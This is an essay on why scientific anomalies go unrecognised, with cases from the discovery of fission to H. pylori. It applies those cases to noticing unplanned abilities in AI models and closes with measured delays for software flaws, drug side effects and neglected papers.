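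By 1937 the Berlin group was inventing unusual long-lived nuclear states to explain at least nine different decays. By July 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić, in Paris, had found a substance that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they supposed it was something chemically similar and closer to uranium. That November, Hahn and Strassmann thought they had found radium. Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, urged them to test it more thoroughly, and in December they showed that it was barium.

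Hahn and Strassmann (1939) published the finding on 6 January in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, warning that strange coincidences might have misled them. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch had already worked out an explanation over the Christmas holidays. Frisch then detected the energetic fragments with a simple ionisation chamber, and by 16 January he had submitted two papers, one with Meitner. The explanation and its confirmation took less than four weeks, after more than four years of confusion.

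Segrè and another member of Fermi's group, Edoardo Amaldi, both later thought that physicists could have discovered fission as early as 1935. That is plausible, since the chemistry Noddack asked for was feasible and Frisch's apparatus was simple. But someone would have had to spend weeks looking for a result that had practically no chance of occurring, according to the best available theory.

### A planet in the margin

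On 8 and 10 May 1795 the French astronomer Michel Lalande measured the position of what he took to be a star. It was Neptune, which astronomers did not discover until 1846. Between the measurements the planet had moved past a neighbouring star, so the two objects crossed Lalande's telescope in a different order on the second night.

Standish (2002), in *Early Observations and Modern Ephemerides*, reports that an unidentified person noticed the discrepancy and wrote a note beside each entry, referring to the other and blaming a mix-up in the recorded altitudes. Lalande's uncle later assembled the observations into a published catalogue. If the notes date from that same week, observing on one more clear night would have shown the "star" moving again. Even years later, anyone who checked the recorded position with a telescope would have found the "star" missing.

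Galileo came close to discovering Neptune much earlier. He recorded it three times while charting Jupiter's moons in the winter of 1612–13. On 28 January 1613 he noted that two "fixed stars" in line with Jupiter had seemed farther apart the night before. Nobody realised that one of them was Neptune until 1979, when Stillman Drake and Charles Kowal searched his notebooks for it. Galileo had less evidence than the writer of Lalande's margin notes, who had two measured positions that disagreed, but he too had seen the movement that distinguishes a planet from a star.

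### The ozone readings that NASA did not delete

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling steeply every southern spring. The American satellite Nimbus-7 had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978. According to a story that appears in textbooks, NASA missed the hole because its software had discarded the low readings as errors.

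Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician, kept hearing at conferences that NASA's software had deleted the data showing the Antarctic ozone hole, so he wrote to NASA to check. He published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team, told him that the software never deleted data. It flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but kept them (100 Dobson units equal a one-millimetre layer of pure ozone at standard temperature and pressure). McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had given a wrong answer on the television programme NOVA.

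Bhartia and McPeters explain why the limit existed in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software converted the satellite's ultraviolet measurements into ozone amounts by comparing them with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process anything far outside that range. The number of flags jumped when the team reached the data for October 1983. Bhartia and McPeters write that staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

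The team was about nine months behind in processing its data because its computers were slow and it lacked digital data links. Accounts differ on when it processed the October readings. It did so in June 1984 according to Bhartia and McPeters, was working on them in July according to McPeters's earlier letter, and started in August according to RealClimate, a website written by climate scientists.

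The team first suspected the instrument, which had outlived its design life, and compared its readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole. The satellite showed less than 180 units, while the station reported about 300. The station's figure was wrong because its observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but NASA did not know that. It had no second station to check against, since Halley Bay did not send its figures to the international archive. In October 1984 new readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference to be held in Prague the following August.

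McPeters and Bhartia were both on the team and had a reputation to defend, but the conference summary supports them because they submitted it about five months before the British paper came out. Farman, who had no wish to flatter NASA, also supports them. In an interview that a reader quoted under RealClimate's article, he complained that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and nobody was looking, but added that "at least they didn't delete it". The deletion story is therefore false. Farman's complaint is partly right because the readings did go unexamined for months, but his guess that NASA learned of the problem around January 1985 is too late.

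There were other chances to speed up the discovery. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre about low ozone values at Halley Bay and asked whether satellite data confirmed them. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while Goddard, another NASA centre, handled the satellite instruments. Staff at Wallops passed the letter to a colleague, and there is no record that it went any further. Shanklin also recalls asking the satellite group directly and getting no reply. Nobody could have answered promptly anyway, because that month's data had not yet been processed.

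At a conference in 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone over Syowa station. According to another RealClimate reader, attendees told him to check the instrument's calibration.

A low reading was also less informative than it looks now. Bhartia and McPeters point out that satellites had occasionally measured values around 200 units over Antarctica since 1970. The decline from year to year was new. Shanklin was the first to plot the lowest spring values over the long run of Halley records, and he says this plot convinced Farman.

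### Two secrets of 1967, one of them doubtful

A pulsar is a spinning remnant of a dead star that sends out radio waves in regular pulses. Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd signal in August 1967. Physics Today's *Detection of the first pulsar* recounts that she captured the individual pulses on 28 November. She and her colleagues published the discovery in early 1968.

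In the summer of 1967, Charles Schisler was watching for Soviet missiles at a US Air Force radar station in Alaska. *Charles Schisler, radio astronomer of 1967, and his Messier Objects type list* (2007), an account of a talk he gave 40 years later, describes how he noticed a signal that sank towards the horizon instead of rising as a missile would. It came back 23 hours and 56 minutes later, which is how long the stars take to return to the same place in the sky. Schisler had learned to navigate bombers by the stars and recognised the interval at once. His commander was not interested, but Schisler drove for hours to the nearest library, found a catalogue of radio sources and matched his signal to the Crab nebula, which contains a pulsar.

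Over the following year he logged about a dozen sources, some of them pulsars, according to Physics Today's *Air force had early warning of pulsars* (2007). The military had classified the work, and he did not tell astronomers at large until August 2007, when he was 81.

Schisler has only a weak claim to have discovered pulsars first. His radar filtered out steady sources, so the signal he saw must have been varying quickly, but his screen could not show a train of pulses. An astronomer who heard about the signal in 1967 would have had good reason to point a better receiver at the Crab nebula. But Bell's group discovered pulsars within months, so the 40 years of silence harmed Schisler much more than astronomy.

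Gamma-ray bursts are brief, very powerful flashes from distant space. The US Air Force's Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded one on 2 July 1967, and the Los Alamos scientists who ran the detectors announced the discovery in 1973. *Gamma-Ray Burst Observations at High Energy with the Fermi Large Area Telescope* (2010) attributes the delay to secrecy, stating that the authorities immediately classified the first detections. Bonnell and Klebesadel (1996) deny this in *A brief history of the discovery of cosmic gamma-ray bursts*, writing that Vela was essentially an unclassified research programme and that neither the data nor the discovery was secret.

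Ray Klebesadel was one of the discoverers, so he is not a neutral witness, but the details of the work support his account. He and his colleague Roy Olson found the 1967 event only in 1969, while looking back through old data. The detectors produced many false alarms. *The Weapons-Test Connection*, Eckhardt's 1982 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, describes a search by hand through records from May 1967 to August 1968. One satellite had logged 73 events and its twin about 100, but only eight had reached both within ten seconds of each other. Seven of those barely rose above the background, and five of the seven matched solar flares. That left three unexplained signals, only one of them strong.

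In June 1970 the group decided that a single strong event was not enough to publish. It might have come from the Sun, and they were uneasy that no telescope had seen anything unusual at the same moment. To rule out the Sun they needed the burst's direction, which they could work out from the difference in its arrival times at two satellites. If the satellites are a distance d apart and the burst reaches the second a time Δt after the first, the angle θ between the burst's direction and the line joining the satellites is given by cos θ = cΔt/d, where c is the speed of light. The Velas orbited in pairs about 250,000 kilometres apart, a distance light crosses in 0.83 seconds, so a lag of 0.4 seconds would put the source at about 61 degrees to that line.

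The satellites launched in 1967 could not time a burst accurately enough to determine its angle. Those launched in 1969 and 1970 could time one to about 0.2 seconds, which gave the angle to within about 10 degrees. But a fault in the 1969 pair produced many false events, and Klebesadel and Olson had to write software to filter them out. Once the software worked, they quickly found a dozen bursts. NASA adds that another Los Alamos scientist, Ian Strong, joined the work in 1972, the year the group eliminated nearly all its doubts.

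Slow analysis explains the delay much better than secrecy does. Tom Cline at NASA had also detected strange signals with a civilian satellite and was approaching the same conclusion, but he did not publish before Los Alamos did. The Los Alamos group might have been faster if it had had more staff or if its job had been to find new kinds of star. Its caution in 1970 was reasonable and probably spared astronomers a premature announcement.

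### Penicillin after Fleming

Alexander Fleming quickly recognised that he had found something. In September 1928, at St Mary's Hospital in London, he saw that mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria and that the colonies around it were dissolving. Over the following months he showed that fluid from the mould killed several kinds of dangerous bacteria and did not poison healthy animals. He named the fluid penicillin and published his findings in 1929.

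The full title of Fleming's paper mentions the use of penicillin to isolate a bacterium then thought to cause influenza. Fleming wanted to use it to clear other microbes out of a laboratory dish. He suggested that it might also work as an antiseptic, but he never gave it to infected mice to see whether they recovered. Penicillin was unstable and hard to extract. A group of London chemists under Harold Raistrick tried to extract it in the early 1930s, but they lost most of it in the process and moved on to other work.

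Howard Florey and Ernst Chain revived research on penicillin at Oxford shortly before the Second World War. On 25 May 1940 their team infected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the four treated mice were alive.

The delay in recognising penicillin's value depends on which property one means. Fleming saw within weeks that it kills bacteria, but nobody showed that it could cure an infection inside the body for nearly twelve years. Some of that time went on chemistry that was difficult in 1929. But the powder that saved infected mice at Oxford was still mostly impurities, so the decisive test could have been done without a pure drug once people thought penicillin worth several months of tedious extraction.

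### X-rays and the spoiled plates

On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was passing current through a glass tube wrapped in black card when a chemically coated screen some distance away began to glow. Light could not get through the card, and the cathode rays that physicists already knew about travel only a few centimetres through air, so neither could explain the glow. Röntgen spent the next seven weeks testing what the new rays would pass through, photographed the bones of his wife's hand, and submitted his paper on 28 December.

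Physicists had been using tubes similar to Röntgen's for about twenty years before he discovered X-rays in 1895, and these must have given off X-rays for much of that time. William Crookes, who developed many of them, is said to have returned fogged photographic plates to the manufacturer as defective. In another story, an Oxford physicist whose plates kept fogging told an assistant to store them somewhere else. Both stories may be embellished, but the explanations were sensible, since plates did sometimes arrive spoiled. Pathologists had similarly ordinary explanations for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* before anyone connected it with ulcers.

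A better-documented case occurred in Philadelphia on 22 February 1890. The physicist Arthur Goodspeed and the photographer William Jennings had been photographing electric sparks, and left some unexposed plates on a table with two coins on top. Goodspeed then demonstrated a Crookes tube nearby. When Jennings developed the plates, one showed two dark discs that neither man could explain, and they put it away with other failures. After news of Röntgen's discovery of X-rays reached them in 1896, they found the plate, set up the same apparatus and produced a similar picture. Goodspeed claimed no credit for the discovery.

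## Why some people recognised an anomaly and others dismissed it

Röntgen investigated a glowing screen while Goodspeed put a strange photographic plate away, but they had seen different things, so it is hard to say why they responded differently. A closer comparison comes from New York in the 1950s, where Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner each independently injected rabbits with papain, an enzyme from the papaya plant. Both saw the animals' ears flop over, but only Thomas found out why. The sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox interviewed both men and published the story in 1958.

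### Two scientists and the same floppy ears

Neither Thomas nor Kellner was studying ears. *Lewis Thomas and droopy rabbit ears* (Bashyam, 2007) explains that Thomas wanted to know what damages the heart, skin and joints in rheumatic fever. He suspected enzymes that break down protein, so he injected rabbits with several that were easy to get. None caused the damage he was looking for, but within hours of a papain injection the rabbits' ears drooped. They stood up again after three or four days, then drooped again after another injection. Kellner was studying how such enzymes injure muscle, including heart muscle, and his injections did injure it.

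Both men were curious about the ears and assumed that cartilage, the stiff tissue that holds an ear up, was too inert to be involved. Thomas looked at slices of the drooping ears under a microscope, saw none of the usual signs of damage, ran short of rabbits and went back to other work. He returned to the problem when he wanted something striking to show a class of medical students. This time he compared slices from treated and untreated rabbits side by side and saw that much of the material between the cartilage cells had disappeared.

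Thomas still couldn't fully explain the effect when he published it in 1956. *Reversible Collapse of Rabbit Ears* reports that purified papain enzyme did not reproduce the effect of crude papain, so he didn't know which ingredient was responsible. But he could produce the collapse at will and protect one ear by blocking its blood supply for 15 minutes during the injection.

Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, finds no real difference between Thomas's and Kellner's first observations and attributes the outcome to what happened afterwards. The obstacles Barber and Fox identified were a shortage of rabbits, the assumption about cartilage, lack of time, and more interesting work elsewhere. Several of these also delayed Thomas. The most important difference may be that Kellner's main experiment was working. Thomas's had failed, so the rabbits' ears were his most interesting result.

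Two people interviewed after the event can't establish a general rule, of course.

### Red spades and black hearts

Thomas and Kellner at least saw that something odd had happened. *On the Perception of Incongruity* (Bruner and Postman, 1949) showed that people can look straight at an anomaly and see something normal. Bruner and Postman showed 28 students five playing cards each, one at a time. Some of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. They showed each card for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer and longer, until the student named it correctly twice in a row or the exposure reached one second.

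On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards after one second. All but one of the students reported a trick card as a normal one at least once, for instance calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. Half reported a compromise, such as a purple or rusty black spade. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

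Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could say what. Six complained that the symbols were upside down, which is how a black heart looks to someone who takes it for a spade. Four of the six went on to recognise the card.

Experience with trick cards helped a great deal. Students who got a trick card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it. This fell to 230 after they had recognised one other trick card, and to 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards did not help, as students still needed 420 milliseconds to recognise a trick card afterwards. Bruner and Postman admit that their design did not separate practice from expectation, but the result for normal cards suggests that practice alone did not produce the improvement.

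Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they don't expect. This explanation is more controversial than the delay in recognising unexpected cards, and it may be too strong, since a red spade could take longer to recognise simply because it is unfamiliar. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's online atlas of replications records that Horner and Tung repeated the experiment in 2011 with mixed results. It quotes them as finding the evidence "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities."

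### What laboratories do with a surprising result

Professional scientists have time to examine a surprising result, and they can repeat the experiment. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended and recorded the weekly meetings of three leading US molecular biology laboratories, and had every result classified as expected or unexpected. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein, Green and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 of these meetings, covering 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions.

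The scientists usually blamed the method first, suspecting, for example, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They did this for 196 of the 223 surprises and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27 (12%). Interviews suggested that they were relying on their knowledge of how often experiments go wrong. Blaming the method first is reasonable in a field where preparing samples and running instruments can fail in many unexpected ways, as *The Cycle of Doubt* (Woo and Walsh, 2025) describes.

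The scientists followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 recurred. They then explained 51 of these theoretically and 33 methodologically. About a third of the surprises they followed up therefore ended with a theoretical explanation, nearly three times the share that had received one at first. These figures support Dunbar's remark to Times Higher Education that a single revolutionary result does not make scientists revise their thinking.

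The other 69 surprises got no follow-up. If a third of those were also worth a new explanation, the three laboratories missed about 23 findings. The true number is probably lower, because scientists presumably follow up the results that look most promising. Even so, good laboratories seem to drop real effects routinely, and which ones they drop seems to depend heavily on which results get a second trial.

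Fugelsang and colleagues then gave 32 students a simpler problem. The students read either a plausible or an implausible account of how a red pill might make people happy, and then saw data on 40 patients, one at a time. At first they gave less weight to strong data if the account was implausible. By the fortieth patient, this difference was no longer statistically significant.

However, more data doesn't help people who are looking for something else. In a simulated genetics task that Dunbar also designed, some students kept looking for evidence for their original hypothesis after they got a puzzling result. According to Global Cognition, none of them discovered how the genes worked, while students who made explaining the result their new goal tended to succeed.

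In 1993, the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer sorted the possible reactions to anomalous data into seven types. The examples in the table come from cases already described, and they match the types approximately.

| Response | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Gives the data no thought | Schisler's commander, told of a strange radar signal |
| Rejecting | Blames an error or a fraud | The reader of Lalande's notebook who suspected a mix-up |
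| Excluding | Treats the data as outside the theory's subject | A muscle researcher with floppy-eared rabbits |
| Holding in abeyance | Accepts the data and leaves the explanation for later | The Los Alamos group with one strong gamma-ray burst |
| Reinterpreting | Accepts the data but explains them by the old theory | The spelling checker who thought the model had memorised a postscript |
| Changing the edges | Adds a special assumption to the old theory | The Berlin group's long-lived nuclear states |
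| Changing the theory | Gives up a central belief | Meitner and Frisch on uranium |

In 1998 Chinn and Brewer added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are right. Most histories of science count only a change of theory as full recognition, but the differences between the other responses affect how long recognition is delayed. If someone holds a result in abeyance, it stays on record as real and the next person can start from it, but if someone has blamed it on a mix-up, the next person has to disprove the mix-up first.

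### Kuhn, Barber and Stent

Thomas Kuhn used the playing cards as a model of scientific discovery in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or "paradigm", that gives them detailed expectations. The framework makes anomalies visible, because only someone with a precise expectation can notice a small departure from it. It also gives scientists a reason to set most anomalies aside, since examining every one would leave little time for other work, and many later turn out to have ordinary explanations. Scientists question the framework itself only when an anomaly persists or touches something central, and they seldom abandon it until they have an alternative.

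The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. She treats everyday science as testing, in which researchers have methods for working out which of their assumptions has failed. They can use the same methods when the framework itself is in question, so a revolution need not be like suddenly seeing a black spade as a heart. The laboratory meetings fit her account fairly well, because the biologists first blamed their methods, then tested that explanation and often gave it up.

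Bernard Barber, who had interviewed Thomas and Kellner, put more weight on social causes. In a 1961 article in *Science*, he argued that scientists resist discoveries because of their existing theories, their ideas about proper method and sometimes their religion, but also because of who reports them. He said that specialists distrust outsiders and senior scientists distrust junior ones. In one of his examples, the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name had accidentally been left off, as the work of a crank. It changed its mind when it learned who had written the paper.

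The claim about age has not held up well. In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues examined how quickly British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution, and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Barber's claim about reputation has held up better, though Noddack's case supports it only weakly.

In a 1972 essay, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if nobody can connect it to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. He thought some discoveries fail for this reason, with prejudice playing little part. His main example was the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA can carry hereditary traits from one bacterium to another. Chemists believed DNA was a repetitive molecule, so geneticists could not see how it might store information and, according to Stent, did little with the result.

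The geneticist Joshua Lederberg disputed this history. He had read Avery's paper as a student in January 1945 and started experiments because of it. A discovery can evidently be premature for most of a field and immediately useful to one person in it. Stent's test is also easier to apply afterwards, when people know which steps were missing. The distinction is still helpful, because a more open-minded audience would have shortened the delays Barber describes but done much less for a result that nobody knew how to use.

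### Bacteria in the stomach

*Helicobacter pylori* is a spiral bacterium that lives in the human stomach and causes most ulcers of the stomach and duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Examples for all three theories come from the history of its discovery. In 1893 the Italian pathologist Giulio Bizzozero described spiral bacteria in the stomachs of dogs. In 1899 Walery Jaworski, a Polish doctor, found similar bacteria in fluid from human stomachs and suspected that they caused disease. In 1940 two Boston doctors, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, found spiral bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined after surgery.

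Then in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer took biopsies from 1,180 patients and found no such bacteria. Palmer concluded that the earlier sightings were contamination, probably from the mouth. This was sensible, since most doctors thought stomach acid would kill any bacteria there.

Palmer found no bacteria in 1,180 patients, and the size of the study made the result convincing. If just 1% of the patients had carried visible bacteria, the chance of finding none would have been 0.99^1180, or about 1 in 140,000. But a large sample only protects against bad luck, and Palmer had used a standard stain that shows these bacteria poorly. A stain that misses them in one patient will tend to miss them in the next thousand. A silver stain, which already existed, would have shown them clearly.

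Palmer's conclusion discouraged others from looking, though some doctors saw the bacteria anyway. In 1975 two British doctors, Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones, photographed bacteria in the stomachs of most of their ulcer patients. When they tried to grow the bacteria, they got a common hospital contaminant instead.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed the bacteria in a routine biopsy in June 1979. Copeland, drawing on work by the philosopher Paul Thagard, notes that Warren happened to be using enough magnification to see them. Warren then used the silver stain and found them repeatedly, usually beside inflamed tissue. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, suggests that Warren's job helped. A pathologist examines every sample by a fixed routine, and Warren paid more attention to what kept appearing on the slides than to what stomach specialists believed.

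Warren struggled to interest those specialists until 1981, when Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him. They tried for months to grow the bacteria. Laboratory staff assumed they would grow as fast as the bacteria they seemed related to, so dishes with no growth after two days were thrown away. Over Easter 1982, staff left some dishes in the incubator for five days, and colonies grew. In a study of 100 patients, Warren and Marshall found the bacteria in 58, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers.

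Specialists were still not persuaded. Marshall had no animal he could infect, so in 1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria himself. A biopsy showed the bacteria and inflammation in his stomach, according to Hektoen International (2022), and he recovered without antibiotics. The experiment supported the claim that the bacteria cause inflammation, but it did not show that they cause ulcers, because he never developed one.

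Better evidence came from a treatment trial published in 1993, in which ulcers came back within a year in 8% of the patients who had taken antibiotics and 86% of those who had not. In February 1994, nearly 15 years after Warren first saw the bacterium, an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry it.

Kimball Atwood, a doctor, argued in 2004 that the profession had accepted the idea that bacteria cause ulcers about as fast as the evidence justified, though writers often tell this as a story of stubborn experts, as Barber's theory would predict. Atwood is mostly right about the years after 1984, because the bacteria might have been settling in stomachs that were already damaged, many people carry them without ever having an ulcer, and the large treatment trials took time. The profession's record in the 25 years before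 Warren is much harder to defend, because one study with an unsuitable stain outweighed several sightings of the bacteria, and few people checked its result with a better stain.

### Six conditions, and whether they hold for AI models

The people who recognised an anomaly tended to have a clear expectation that the observation contradicted, an easy way to repeat the observation, a record of it, a possible explanation, freedom to follow it up, and listeners who believed them. No case met all six conditions. Some are easier to meet when studying an AI model than when studying a rabbit, and others are harder.

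A red spade surprises only someone who knows that spades are black. Yaqub argues more generally that an event that contradicts no theory is merely chance. Developers have few firm expectations about what a new model can do on any particular task, so when it shows an unplanned ability, they may see just one more surprising output among many. Before testing a model, they could write down predictions, including a list of things they are fairly sure it can't do. Anyone reading the outputs could then see when one contradicts a prediction.

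An expectation can also be too firm, as it was for the student who called a heart a spade 44 times. Someone who believes that models only repeat their training text will explain away most of what they see. Experience may correct this. If the effect of earlier trick cards carries over to AI, people who have recognised one unplanned ability should recognise the next more quickly. Some evidence suggests that open-mindedness also matters outside the laboratory. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) studied a change in library cataloguing rules that moved journals to new shelves and exposed scientists to unfamiliar papers. Afterwards, scientists who were more open published more innovative papers than those who were less open.

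AI researchers have their clearest advantage in repeating tests. Rerunning a prompt usually takes seconds and costs very little, whereas Thomas ran out of rabbits. But odd outputs are also far more common than odd results in animal experiments, and most of them mean nothing. Suppose a real ability shows up again in 80% of reruns and a fluke in 5%. Each successful rerun then multiplies the odds that the ability is real by 16. In a laboratory where one anomaly in three is real, the odds start at 1 to 2, and one successful repeat raises them to 8 to 1. If only one odd output in 500 reflects a real ability, the odds start at 1 to 499, and it takes three successful reruns in a row to reach about 8 to 1.

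For 10,000 odd outputs, 20 of them real, a company would need about 10,550 reruns to apply this rule. It would end up with 11 or 12 candidates, about ten of them real. It would also throw away the other ten real abilities, because each has only a 51% chance of passing three reruns in a row. A computer could do the reruns overnight, though someone would still need a way to judge whether the same thing had happened again. (The percentages are invented, but any rule strict enough to remove most flukes will lose some unreliable abilities.)

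Exact repetition also can't expose a consistent mistake. A model that has memorised a solution will produce it every time, just as Palmer's stain failed every time. The conditions have to change too, and scientists have sometimes benefited from changing them by accident. Yaqub gives the example of experiments on how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light. Most researchers carefully kept the lighting the same, but Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were sloppier and sometimes left their dishes near a window, which is how they found that daylight changes the survival rate. A tester who puts every question to a model in the same format may likewise miss what a different format would reveal.

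Software makes it easy to record a model's output, but repeating the result also requires the exact version of the model, the full input, the settings and any tools the model used. Thomas could buy more rabbits when he returned to studying their ears, whereas a user who returns to an old transcript may find that the developer has withdrawn the model. A newer model may well have the same ability, but without the old weights nobody can tell how long people had missed it.

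The need for an explanation is probably a smaller obstacle to recognising AI capabilities than it was to recognising nuclear fission or stomach bacteria. People can accept that a model breaks fifty new ciphers without knowing how, just as Thomas could show that papain collapses ears before he knew which ingredient did it. Stent's kind of prematurity should therefore rarely delay recognition of an ability whose results are easy to check. It could matter more for abilities that are hard to score, such as giving good strategic advice, because people might want to understand how the model does it before crediting it with skill. The more common difficulty is that a reader can attribute almost any striking output to luck or memorised text, often correctly.

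Whether people can follow up an anomaly depends more on their time than on the cost of computing. Copeland cites interviews with researchers and jazz musicians who recognised that something unexpected might be valuable but didn't pursue it because they had other responsibilities. Many people who see a model do something odd will be in Kellner's position, with a main task that is going well and no reason to leave it. A programmer who asks for a bug fix and gets one by a surprising method already has what they wanted. Thomas's example suggests that a company might learn more from staff whose experiments have failed, or who have to find something interesting to show a class, than from staff with a deadline. Models also change so quickly that someone who puts a puzzle aside for a few years, as scientists often have, may find that nobody cares about that model any more.

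A discoverer's credibility should matter less with AI, as long as the model is still available. Warren and Marshall had to persuade doctors who would need biopsies, the right stain and several days to check their claim. A user who finds an unexpected ability in a model can publish the prompt, and a stranger with access to the same model can try it within minutes. Such a quick test would have helped Noddack. Publishing the prompt works poorly for an ability that appears only rarely, because most people who try it may conclude that the user made it up. If nobody can run the model any more, readers have only the user's word and a screenshot.

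## Average delays in software flaws, medicines and neglected papers

The historical cases had delays of 50 days to 234 years, but people retell them because they are unusual, so they can't show how long a typical delay lasts. Researchers have measured larger samples of delays for security flaws in software, harmful effects of medicines and scientific papers that went uncited for years, using a single method within each field.

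### Flaws in software

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it. The study linked 5,914 publicly listed vulnerabilities to their fixes in 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and estimated lifetimes for 5,436 of them.

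Software projects keep a dated record of every change, so it is usually easy to tell when a flaw was fixed, but harder to tell when it was introduced. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the date of introduction by tracing the lines around each fix back to the changes that had last touched them, then taking a weighted average of those changes' dates. The estimate is unreliable for a single flaw, with errors that have a standard deviation of about 930 days, but the errors largely cancel out in a big sample. For 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, the estimated average time from introduction to fix was only 117 days too long.

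The median lifetime was 1,078 days, almost three years, and the mean was 1,501 days. A tenth of the flaws lasted less than about six months, and another tenth lasted more than nine and a half years. In terms of the five dates in the life of an ability, a flaw's lifetime runs from presence to a little after disclosure. It somewhat overstates the noticing delay because it includes the time programmers took to write the repair. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports on a different sample, in which half of the vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for more than a year, so the median may be much shorter in other samples.

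The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every flaw had the same chance of being found each year. The mean lifetime of 1,501 days implies a chance of about 22% a year. A flaw that had survived for ten years would then be no more likely to be found in the next year than one added last week. Within the three largest projects, a flaw's type made no significant difference to its lifetime.

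Automated searching had less effect than one might expect. Fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, came into wide use around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues could see no resulting change in the lifetimes of Linux flaws. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another batch in 2019, and two of the USB flaws that a fuzzer found had been there for about 13 years. (Fuzzers also find many bugs that never get an official listing, so the sample may miss some of their benefit.)

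Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, measured the time between a private group learning of a software flaw and an outsider making it public. The group developed exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Ablon and Bogart's employer, the American research organisation RAND Corporation, had obtained records of 207 exploits from the group. For the 127 with suitable records, the median time was 5.07 years. It was under 1.51 years for a quarter of them and over 9.53 years for another quarter.

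The RAND figure measures the time from when somebody recognized a flaw to when it was disclosed, so it doesn't measure how long the flaw went unnoticed. RAND's five years also shouldn't be added to the three years in the other sample, because a flaw's lifetime in the code already includes any period when somebody knew about it and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's sample is small and perhaps unusual, and that it can't show how often a spy agency finds the same flaw in secret.

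### Medicines and papers

A medicine's side effects are present from the first dose, but the companies testing it can easily miss them. According to MDedge, a medical news site, most of the main trials before approval in the United States enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has an 18% chance of occurring at least once among 1,000 patients.

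*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) tracked all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals on safety grounds, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and official safety announcements. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines had at least one of these events. For those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half fell between 2.5 and 6.0 years. This delay runs from approval, a proxy for when the safety problem was first present, to disclosure. An AI model's release date can serve as a similar proxy for when a capability was first present.

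*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a median of 2.2 years to the first safety action for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. This apparently shorter delay doesn't show that regulators have become faster, because the count includes ordinary new label warnings, which are much more common than the serious events that Downing and colleagues counted.

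Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) searched about 20 million articles for them. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then collected more than 20 in the next four. Van Raan fixed the sleeping periods in advance, at five to ten years, so the search can't give a median delay. Other things being equal, doubling the length of the sleep reduced the number of sleeping beauties by about 85%.

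Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measured delayed recognition without using fixed periods. For each of 22.4 million papers, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year, and scored how far its yearly citations fell below that line. They dated the paper's awakening to the year when the gap was widest. The 15 papers with the highest scores took between 46 and 101 years to awaken, with a median of 67. Across all papers, the scores varied continuously, with no typical value.

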